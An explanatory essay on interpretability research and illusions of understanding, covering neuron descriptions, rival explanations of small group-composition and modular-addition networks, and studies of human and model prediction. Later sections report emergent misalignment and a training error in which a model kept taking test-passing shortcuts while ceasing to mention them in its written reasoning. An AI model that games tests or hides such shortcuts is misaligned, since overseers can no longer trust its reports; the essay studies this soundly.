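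*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, used tests that a description could fail. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron in another Qwen language model. A separate language model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate strongly in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. The descriptions also helped it simulate the neuron's activations word by word. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones, they recovered 73% of the recoverable performance lost by switching the neuron off.

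These tests supply the definite predictions that were missing in 2021, but the variety of the test passages matters as much as the 95% accuracy, because the old mistake could still go unnoticed if they all came from one source. If they all came from Quora, the description "song titles" would probably pick out the ones that activate neuron 221 most. It would fail only if the test also covered the strongest activations in text from Wikipedia or novels.

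Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This is impressive evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but a new question about a song might also activate neuron 221 very strongly, and the researcher would still not know about the dates.

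Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates a language model's neurons and what the neurons add to its output. One neuron helps produce the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only the inputs would see two unrelated topics, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't include "John". Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

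Switching a neuron off is a stronger test than reading its top sentences, because it can show that the neuron makes no difference. But given the words "at once", the 1% excludes any neuron that contributed something about songs in one text and something about dates in another, although this is closer to what seemed to happen with neuron 221.

The old and new results are about different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the 768 numbers in BERT's final output, which they called neurons. The 2026 studies of language models looked at neurons inside the layers, each of which applies a simple rule to its total. A random mixture could easily be as readable as one of BERT's output numbers without being as readable as one of these inner neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random directions in their analysis of what neurons do, which is the right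 comparison here, but the 95% figure comes from comparing passages that activate a neuron with random text.

Neurons have also done fairly well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons whose descriptions suggested that they would detect harmful text. These neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the descriptions had been mostly imaginary, the neurons should have done no better than randomly chosen ones.

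It is less clear how far the results extend to other networks. Commenting on the Goodfire research in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of the work should carry over.

Understanding single neurons may also leave much of a network unexplained. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they tested raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 language models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but it has so many more neurons that the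 number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a single, clear job, a researcher who knew every job would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce the next word.

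## What happened when three teams explained the same kind of network?

Three teams studied the same kind of small neural network and reached different conclusions about how it works. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that it sorts its inputs into sets. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier teams had described real properties of the neurons, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

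### Combining rearrangements

The network learns to combine two rearrangements of five objects. For example, three cards might start in the order red, green, blue. Swapping the first two cards gives green, red, blue, and then moving the last card to the front gives blue, green, red. Together, the two steps do the same thing as swapping the first and last cards. Doing the two steps the other way round gives red, blue, green, so the order of the steps matters.

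Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of rearrangements to combine. Wu and colleagues trained their networks on 40% of the pairs, and the networks then got almost all of the pairs right.

The network has one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron stores a number for every rearrangement that could come first, and another for every rearrangement that could come second. It adds the two numbers that match its input and replaces a negative total with zero. The network uses the resulting activations to score each of the 120 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score.

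Some neurons keep track of whether a rearrangement is even or odd. Any rearrangement can be built up by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps it takes is either always even or always odd. Combining them works like adding even and odd numbers, so two odd rearrangements make an even one. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that adds 1 if the first rearrangement is even and −1 if it is odd, and does the opposite for the second:

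| First | Second | Neuron's total | Activation | Combined rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

This neuron is active in only one of the two cases where the answer is odd, but a second neuron with all the signs reversed can be active in the other. Together, the two neurons rule out 60 of the 120 answers. The teams disagreed about how the network selects the answer from the remaining 60.

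### The matrix explanation

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives another matrix. Mathematicians can give each rearrangement a matrix, so that multiplying two of them produces the matrix for the combined rearrangement. They call such a set of matrices a representation. The simplest useful one here has a single number in each grid, 1 for even and −1 for odd. Another, called the standard representation, has a different 4-by-4 matrix for each of the 120 rearrangements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network uses these matrices in three steps:

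1. It looks up the matrices for the two rearrangements.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the right answer.
3. For each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is the answer's score.

Undoing the right answer puts every object back where it started. The matrix that leaves every object in place has four 1s on its diagonal, so the right answer scores 4, and every wrong answer scores less.

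Chughtai and colleagues examined one network closely and found that 7 of its neurons tracked only whether rearrangements were even or odd, 119 used only the standard representation, and 2 were never active. Their algorithm's predicted scores accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's real scores. They could also recover the matrix for the combined rearrangement almost perfectly from the activations. When they removed the part of the activations that carried the 4-by-4 version of this matrix, the network did worse than random guessing. Removing parts the algorithm didn't use made no difference.

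This evidence was persuasive because they had predicted what the network should contain, found it, and shown that the network failed without it. They also found similar patterns in networks trained on six related tasks. But they hadn't fully explained the second step. A neuron can only add numbers and replace negative totals with zero, and they worked out how neurons could use these operations to multiply, but only for the single numbers 1 and −1.

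They also couldn't explain why some representations were more common than others. Another set of 4-by-4 matrices should have worked at least as well as the standard one, but the networks learned it less often across 50 training runs.

### The subgroup explanation

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task and found that a neuron's stored numbers usually took only a few different values, which followed the subgroups of the 120 rearrangements. A subgroup is a set of rearrangements in which combining any two gives a member of the set. For example, 24 of the 120 leave the fifth object where it is, and so does any combination of two of them. The other 96 form four more sets of 24, depending on where the fifth object goes, and mathematicians call all five sets cosets.

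One kind of neuron can check whether the first object ends up in fifth place by adding two numbers. The first number depends only on where the earlier rearrangement sends the first object. It could be, for example, 4 for first place, 2 for second, 0 for third, −2 for fourth and −4 for fifth. The second number depends only on which place the later rearrangement moves to fifth, and is the negative of that place's number. If the first object goes to second place and whatever is in second place then moves to fifth, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. If whatever is in third place moves to fifth instead, the total is 2 − 0 = 2, so the neuron becomes active and counts against every answer with the first object in fifth place. With five objects and five places, 25 checks like this are enough to identify any rearrangement.

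The evidence for this explanation was also strong. In these networks and 100 others trained on six objects, over 99.2% of neurons followed the cosets of some subgroup at least roughly, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that didn't left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and lowered it only to 98% and 99% in the other two.

Stander and colleagues also tested the explanation by altering the networks. If a neuron's two numbers need to cancel out, reversing the sign of both should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin the network's accuracy. Accuracy was 100% when they reversed both and 0% when they reversed only one. They also expected the networks to improve if a total of −2 counted as 2 instead of 0, because a negative total also means the object is in the wrong place. This change cut the networks' already tiny error by a factor of about five million.

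They wrote that they had completely reverse engineered the network. They found no sign that it stored or multiplied matrices, apart from the single numbers for even and odd, and argued that their own explanation also fitted most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence. They warned that several theories can fit the same observations, and said they had become confident in theirs only after altering the networks.

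### Why both explanations fitted

The two algorithms would rank the answers in the same order. With the standard representation, the diagonal sum is always one less than the number of objects that stay in place. An answer's score is therefore one less than the number of objects it puts in the same place as the right answer does. An answer with two objects swapped has three in the right place, so it scores 2, while the right answer scores 4. Counting how many of the 25 checks an answer agrees on gives 3 and 5, so the ranking is the same. Stander and colleagues used this connection to explain why Chughtai and colleagues' predictions had fitted the scores so well.

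Wu and colleagues found that the neurons' stored numbers had both properties, and that a single geometric picture explained why. The picture consists of five points evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three. Each 4-by-4 matrix moves these points the way its rearrangement moves the five objects, and the rearrangements that leave any one point in place form a subgroup.

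Neither earlier team had noticed how the neurons' numbers were related. In Wu and colleagues' explanation, the network has neurons for all 25 checks, every check counts equally, and they all use the same five values, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

The shared values matter, for example, when an answer is right except that two objects are swapped. Two of the 25 checks concern those objects in those places. Because the checks use the same values, their totals are opposites, such as 2 and −2. One total must be positive, so one neuron is always active and counts against the wrong answer. If each neuron had its own values, both totals could be negative, and neither neuron would count against the wrong answer. Either way, no neuron counts against the right answer, because its five checks all give zero.

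This also explains why one of the two sets of 4-by-4 matrices was less common than the other. The less common set needs at least 10 points instead of 5, and therefore 100 checks instead of 25. In general, the fewer points a representation needed, the more often Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned it.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network must be. Anyone can measure the accuracy of such a small network by trying all 14,400 pairs, but that requires no understanding of how it works. If an explanation is good, it should provide a shortcut:

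1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the best wrong answer's in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could reduce this lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the right answer must still be ahead.

If the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network, and the real network's differences from it could reduce that lead by at most 7, the real network must get that pair right. If they could reduce it by 12, the method can't guarantee a right answer for that pair, even if the network gives one. A bad explanation can therefore lower the guarantee but can't make it false.

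If Wu and colleagues' explanation is right, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs, because changing the input only changes which neuron has which activation. One run of the idealised network is then enough to calculate it. The whole test took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include the time spent finding the explanation. They did that several times for each network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee.

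Wu and colleagues tried the test on 100 networks. The subgroup explanation guaranteed a minimum accuracy of 0% for all of them. The team's own explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but about 0% for roughly half.

These failures led them to look more closely at the 100 networks. In 45 of them, the neurons either didn't share the same values or lacked some of the combinations that the explanation required. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The 45 networks that didn't fit the explanation still got nearly every pair right, and their neurons still had the properties that the two earlier teams had described. Someone who looked only at the networks' answers or at single neurons would have had no reason to be confused.

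Wu and colleagues warn that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. The subgroup explanation didn't specify everything about the network, so they had to assume the worst about the rest, and they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Stander and colleagues might have filled the gaps in a way that gave a better result. The 0% makes it hard to accept that the subgroup explanation was complete, but it doesn't show that the explanation was false. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because it is a proof about the real network.

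### Why the earlier tests gave no warning

The subgroup explanation had passed every test in which Stander and colleagues altered their networks. As a null control, Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on 128 networks trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no subgroups that could sort the numbers into useful sets, so the subgroup explanation can't be right for these networks.

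| Change to the networks | Accuracy on rearrangements (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on remainders (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the stored numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Count negative totals as positive | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that raises the totals by 1 on average | 88% | 49.80% |
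| Add noise that lowers the totals by 1 on average | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change affected both kinds of network similarly, although noise did more harm to the ones that calculated remainders. Counting negative totals as positive reduced the error in both. Wu and colleagues explain that in networks like these, this change is much like doubling all the activations, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

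The subgroup explanation made definite predictions, and they came true. But a network with a different algorithm would have passed the same tests, much as 8-10-12 fits both "numbers going up by two" and "any ascending numbers". The tests could have ruled out some explanations, such as one in which the signs didn't matter, but not the most important rival explanations.

### Two ways to add on a clock

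A similar dispute arose over networks that learn modular addition, the kind people do on a clock when they work out that three hours after ten is one. Neel Nanda and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that a network did this by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the Clock algorithm and argued that some networks used a different one, called Pizza.

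The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the points halfway between 11 and 1, 10 and 2, and 8 and 4 all lie on the line from 12 to 6, and each pair adds up to 12. But the method fails for numbers opposite each other, because the halfway point is always the centre of the clock, both for 9 and 3, which add up to 12, and for 10 and 4, which add up to 2 on a clock. Networks can get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

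Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers on a 59-hour clock. In a network with a simplified design, the scores for right answers depended on how far apart the two numbers were, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in this network's scores. The Clock formula still accounted for 75%, so a wrong explanation can fit most of the variation. In a network with a more standard design, the scores depended much less on this distance, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used the Clock algorithm.

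Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each type, and looked at all the neurons for one circle together. In both networks, the neurons' totals formed a disc, as you would expect from adding or averaging points on a circle. Adding the angles would have given only the edge of the disc. The neurons in both networks were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of Pizza. After comparing hundreds of other networks, they concluded that both designs use the same algorithm and that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally.

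The two networks still aren't identical. Zhong and colleagues had measured 0.17 for one and 0.85 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low score means the distance between the numbers matters a lot. Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that all the earlier explanations of modular addition describe versions of one general method. In this method, neurons respond to sets of similar numbers, and the network finds the answer where these sets overlap. Two networks can both fit this general description and still carry out the method differently.

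McCracken and colleagues also expect networks trained on related tasks to use subgroups or something similar. They cite Stander and colleagues as refuting Chughtai and colleagues' claim of a universal algorithm, but don't cite Wu and colleagues, who had reported seven months earlier that the subgroup explanation was incomplete.

### From tiny networks to large ones

The researchers in these disputes could try every input, knew the mathematics of the task, and could train as many copies of the network as they liked. If careful teams can mistake a partial explanation for a complete one under such unusually good conditions, they can presumably do so with a language model too, where they can check much less. But three teams working on one task are too small a sample for estimating how often this happens.

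Researchers can also prove some things about small networks instead of inferring them from experiments. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that during training, each neuron almost always settles on a single representation, with its stored numbers related much as Wu and colleagues had observed. Their proof covers a simplified network that squares each total and trains on every pair. For tasks where order matters, it describes the individual neurons but doesn't fully explain how they combine. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that networks with very small starting weights learn to combine longer sequences one representation at a time.

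It is harder to see how the guarantees could work for a large network, because nobody can list every text that a language model might receive, and many questions have no single right answer. Even for the small networks, Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee that covered the networks' confidence as well as their accuracy. Their explanation also did worse on a related task with 60 rearrangements, where it didn't fit 78% of the networks.

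An explanation of one network may not apply to another with the same design and training data. Chughtai and colleagues found that such networks could learn different representations solely because their random starting weights differed, and concluded that studying one wasn't enough to understand the others. Wu and colleagues' 100 networks also differed only in their starting weights, and 45 of them didn't fit the explanation.

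## Can people who feel they understand a network predict it?

Non-experts who feel they understand an AI system may predict its behaviour only slightly better than chance. Researchers also predict the results of some experiments badly, but it is less clear that this shows an illusion, because nobody asked them how well they thought they understood the networks.

Prediction is a useful test of felt understanding because people can't pass it just by finding an explanation satisfying. It works best with new cases, since people may just repeat what they have already seen. But people can sometimes predict a system without understanding it, as Newton did with Pepys's dice problem.

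People can also understand a system but fail to predict it. Language models often generate words partly at random, so even someone who completely understood how one works couldn't predict exactly what it would write. A wrong prediction is therefore a sign of an illusion of understanding only if the person expected to get it right.

### Explanations of single decisions

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who see explanations of a program's individual decisions overrate their understanding of the whole program. Participants played private lenders. The program used seven facts about each borrower, such as their credit history and number of dependents, to estimate their risk of missing a payment. It was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Like a neural network, it was too complicated for a person to follow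 step by step.

Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests. Red shading marked the facts that raised a borrower's estimated risk, and blue marked those that lowered it. Every estimate started from 32%, the share of past borrowers who had defaulted. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points.

Forty people took part under supervision on video calls, and 107 took part online on their own. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. The online group first spent five minutes looking at estimates without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote a short account of how the program made its estimates, and predicted its answers to eight questions. Finally, they saw how many they had got right.

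After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The instructions described what ratings of 1, 4 and 7 meant, as in the original experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth.

| Stage just completed | Average rating, supervised (40) | Average rating, online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at estimates without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
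| Writing an account of the program | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its answers | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The supervised group averaged 2.85 right answers out of eight, and the online group averaged 2.66. Guessing would have averaged 1.86, because six questions had five possible answers and two had three. Participants had learned something about the program, but only enough to get about one more question right than they would have by guessing.

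Making the predictions didn't lower people's ratings in either group. The online group's rating stayed almost the same until they saw their results, then fell by about a point. People can evidently fail a prediction test and still feel that they understand, unless someone shows them the right answers.

Writing an account significantly lowered the ratings only in the supervised group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 for the online group. This difference in time may be why asking people to explain something doesn't always make them doubt their understanding, since someone who writes a quick, vague account may never reach the part they can't explain.

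The online group's final drop in ratings probably didn't come only from rating the same thing repeatedly, because their previous two ratings had barely changed. But people could lower their ratings after seeing a low score without learning what they had misunderstood. The ratings and scores are also averages, so they don't show whether the people who felt they understood the network best were also the best at predicting it.

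It is also unclear how much of the illusion came from the explanations. The online group already rated themselves 4.33 after seeing only the program's estimates, and the explanations added just 0.42. Everyone who answered the prediction questions had already seen explanations, so the explanations may have helped people predict as well as making them more confident.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. Some assumed that a fact such as the number of dependents would always change the risk in the same direction. When they found cases where it didn't, they explained away this evidence against their mental model by judging the AI to be illogical. They may have been right about that, but they still needed to know what the AI did in order to predict it.

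Technical training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, which found that data scientists and machine-learning engineers took visual explanations at face value and missed problems with the data or the AI system.

### Pictures of what a network detects

Researchers who study image networks often use feature visualisation. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to make part of the network more active. The resulting image might resemble a dog's eye, and a researcher who sees it may feel they know what that part of the network detects.

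*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these synthetic images help people predict what a network will do. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same thing in different parts of an image. They also saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, covering the eyes should reduce its activation more than covering the tail.

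People who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who saw ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, or other alternatives, were right 66% to 67% of the time. With 50 people in each group, the small difference between the synthetic images and the alternatives could easily be chance.

A group that saw no reference images still got 60% right. They may have guessed that covering the main object would matter most, which requires no knowledge of the unit. The synthetic images closed only about a fifth of the gap between 60% and a perfect score, even though the test was fairly easy. The researchers had placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least.

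Two of the researchers, experts who knew exactly how the test worked, also took it. They did only slightly better than the other participants, getting 69% right with synthetic images, 73% with ordinary photographs and 62% with neither.

Participants rated their confidence in each choice, not how well they understood the unit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the images teach people little than that people overestimate what they learned from them.

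Later work explains why the images are a poor basis for prediction. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that knowing what activates a unit most isn't enough to reliably predict how it will respond to other inputs without already knowing a lot about the unit. Suppose two units both reach their highest activation, 10, for a dog's whole face. The image that activates each unit most would look the same, but if everything except the eyes were covered, one unit's activation would fall to 9 and the other's to 0.

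Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone could alter a network to produce almost any visualisation they liked without changing how it responded to ordinary photographs. Even an unaltered network processed visualisations along very different paths from ordinary photographs through the first two thirds of its layers. The researchers recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas about a network, not to confirm them.

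The written descriptions of neurons that Tigges and colleagues tested did much better than these pictures, though on a different task. But a language model made the predictions from the descriptions, so the test didn't measure how well people who read them could predict. A researcher could read an accurate description of a neuron and still be wrong about what the neuron will do.

### Can researchers predict experiments?

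Researchers know far more about networks than the lenders in the loan experiment did. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists could predict which of two research ideas had worked better, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its rules. The winner was the idea that did better on most of a set of standard tests. All the ideas and results came from conference papers.

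The study recruited five specialists for each of five topics, including reasoning and alignment. About two thirds of them had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair of ideas. The specialists' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as flipping a coin.

A language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up older papers got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. With so few pairs, its lead over the specialists could be luck, and the specialists' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. But the model also got 77% right on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so some results are almost certainly predictable.

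Taking only the best specialist for each topic would have given 60%. This probably exaggerates how good those specialists were, because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same questions, and some people would score higher than others even if everyone guessed.

The majority vote should have helped if the specialists had some skill and made different mistakes. If five people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. The specialists' answers matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people flipping coins. The specialists seem to have agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce, and the opinions they shared didn't lead them to the right answers.

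The specialists may have shared the opinion that more mathematical ideas are better. Wen and colleagues report that this often misled people when the more mathematical idea was the worse one. Jargon can similarly make a circular explanation more satisfying, although these specialists were judging whether an idea would work, not whether it explained anything.

The experiment tests whether specialists can predict which of two methods will score higher. A specialist can know exactly how both methods work and still not know this, since the result may depend on small details or on the tests used. The specialists gave an answer and a reason for each pair, but these don't show how well they felt they understood the methods. If they regarded their answers as guesses, they had no illusion of understanding.

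### Language models as forecasters

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, language models without special training did no better than guessing, but newer ones can predict the results of some experiments quite well. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to predict how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 changes, and the worst for 69%.

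Predicting the size of the change was harder. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results, but this share differed greatly by task. It was 94% in a task about identifying abusive comments and 39% in one about dog breeds. All five language models underestimated large changes.

These figures can't be compared directly with the specialists' 48.9%. The language models saw the existing program, its score and the exact code of the change, while the specialists had to compare two summaries. Half the changes were meant to make the score worse, which may have made their direction easier to guess than in ordinary research, where people usually propose changes they hope will help. The experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with the same information.

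### A result that experts didn't expect

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model to behave badly in one narrow way could make it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code might encourage users to harm themselves or say that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by other researchers, reports that the original team surveyed experts before publishing and that the experts found the result highly unexpected. The timing mattered because hindsight bias could have made the result seem obvious afterwards.

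The survey suggests that experts' mental models of training were missing something, but not that the experts had been confident in those models. Confusion also worked as it should in this case, because the result clearly contradicted people's expectations about what training on insecure code would do. But they were surprised only because someone asked the trained language model about things other than code. A researcher who had tested only its coding would have found the bad code they expected.

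Knowing about emergent misalignment doesn't make it easy to predict. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether training another model on a given set of examples would make it more prone to a given fault, such as deception or flattery. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%, on a test where guessing would score 50%. The results don't show how well human experts would have done.

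A system built for the task reached 69.7%. One language model reads the training examples, and another scores how strongly they encourage the fault in question and, separately, bad behaviour of any kind. A simple formula combines these scores with how often the fault appeared after other training runs and how prone to it the model being trained already was. The formula relies mostly on the score for bad behaviour of any kind.

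This is a good example of prediction without much understanding. The system can use the fact that broadly bad examples tend to cause many faults, but it doesn't explain what changes inside the network. Chen and colleagues also measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, so the system may predict language models' behavior in ordinary conversations less accurately.

The researchers also asked language models to forecast their own changes after training, and the models did worse than chance. A model's forecast about itself therefore deserves no special trust, at least on this task.

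### Why a language model's account of itself is convincing

A language model can also produce an explanation, in ordinary language, of how it reached an answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer, as showing their working. This makes them seem much easier to understand than a list of weights. A reader who can easily follow each step to the answer may mistake this for understanding what the network did.

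*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) gives further reasons why these explanations are convincing. Developers train language models to be coherent and helpful, so their explanations tend to read well. Language models also tend to agree with users, so an explanation may fit what the reader already believes. Readers without specialist knowledge may also miss mistakes. For example, a patient might be impressed by the technical terms in the reasoning behind a diagnosis, while a doctor might spot a flaw in it.

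A convincing explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not describe what the network did. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no special access to the process that produces their answers, and that they write explanations the same way they write anything else. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the explanation may not describe what the model would have done without the request.

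Reasoning written before an answer is likely to be a better guide to how the network reached it than an explanation written afterwards, because the network uses the earlier text as it writes the answer. But it may not use all of that text, and things the text never mentions can also affect the answer.

People can check a chatbot's explanation of a zipper by taking a zipper apart, but they can't check its explanation of itself just by looking at its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and others and by Fan and others, which found that a language model's explanation often persuades people even when its answer is wrong. Such explanations may also make people worse at noticing wrong answers, which Ajwani and others called "adversarial helpfulness" in 2025.

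An explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful. If a language model's explanation for a wrong diagnosis is that the patient has a rash, the explanation is faithful as long as the rash did determine the model's answer. A reader who finds it persuasive is mistaken about the patient but may be right about the model. A correct answer can also come with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

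### How researchers test whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by removing whatever was important according to the explanation and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if a language model labels a film review negative and gives the word "awful" as the reason, researchers might delete "awful" and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the explanation looks unfaithful.

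Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these tests are reliable for language models. Even removing a comma can change an answer, so a change after deleting "awful" doesn't prove that the word mattered in the way the explanation said. Researchers also need to repeat each test because language models can give different answers to the same question. And deleting words can make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

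An unchanged answer can also be misleading. Language models sometimes still label a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. Herrewijnen and colleagues say this can count as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. But the words may have mattered originally, and something else may have produced the same answer once they were gone, just as neuron B can take over when a researcher switches off neuron A.

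Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating these explanations as arguments for people to judge instead of as reports of what the network did. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, whatever produced the argument. Judging the argument can help the doctor understand that patient, but it doesn't show whether the language model will give good advice about the next patient. The researchers also accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness.

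### Shortcuts that the written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can become less faithful during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training error at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The penalty could train the model to stop mentioning shortcuts even if it kept taking them.

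Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that wasn't part of any released product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. The share of shortcuts that the language model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common.

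Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Someone reading the reasoning would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end. They would conclude that the language model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts, when it was taking more. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the language model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Two small runs can't show how common the problem is, and the reasoning remained useful, since the language model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run with the penalty. But someone who read only the reasoning would have had no reason to be confused by the shortcuts it left out. Google could find them because it also examined the solutions.

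## What exposes an illusion of understanding?

People usually discover an illusion of understanding when they have to use what they think they know and can check the result against something other than their own sense that they understand. The remedy depends on which of the four steps between a wrong mental model and felt confusion has failed. For example, more evidence won't help someone whose mental model predicts nothing definite, because any evidence would fit the model.

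| What went wrong | Remedies for a reader or student | Remedies for a researcher studying a network |
|---|---|---|
| The mental model made no definite prediction | Expect a test of what the text implies | Write down a hypothesis that could turn out to be false |
| No contrary evidence arrived | Summarise the text after a delay, explain it while reading, or apply it to a new case | Try other collections of text, edit the input, or switch off parts of the network |
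| The person didn't register the mismatch | See the right answers | Practise on a network whose secret somebody else knows |
| The person explained the mismatch away | Commit to an answer first | Decide beforehand which results would count against the hypothesis |

### Expecting a test of what a text implies

Readers who say they understand a text may only mean that they remember it. In *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019) suggest that students often think of comprehension as memory, and so judge it by how much they can recall. Someone who has read about the heart might remember that the right side pumps blood to the lungs, but be unable to work out what a leaking valve would do.

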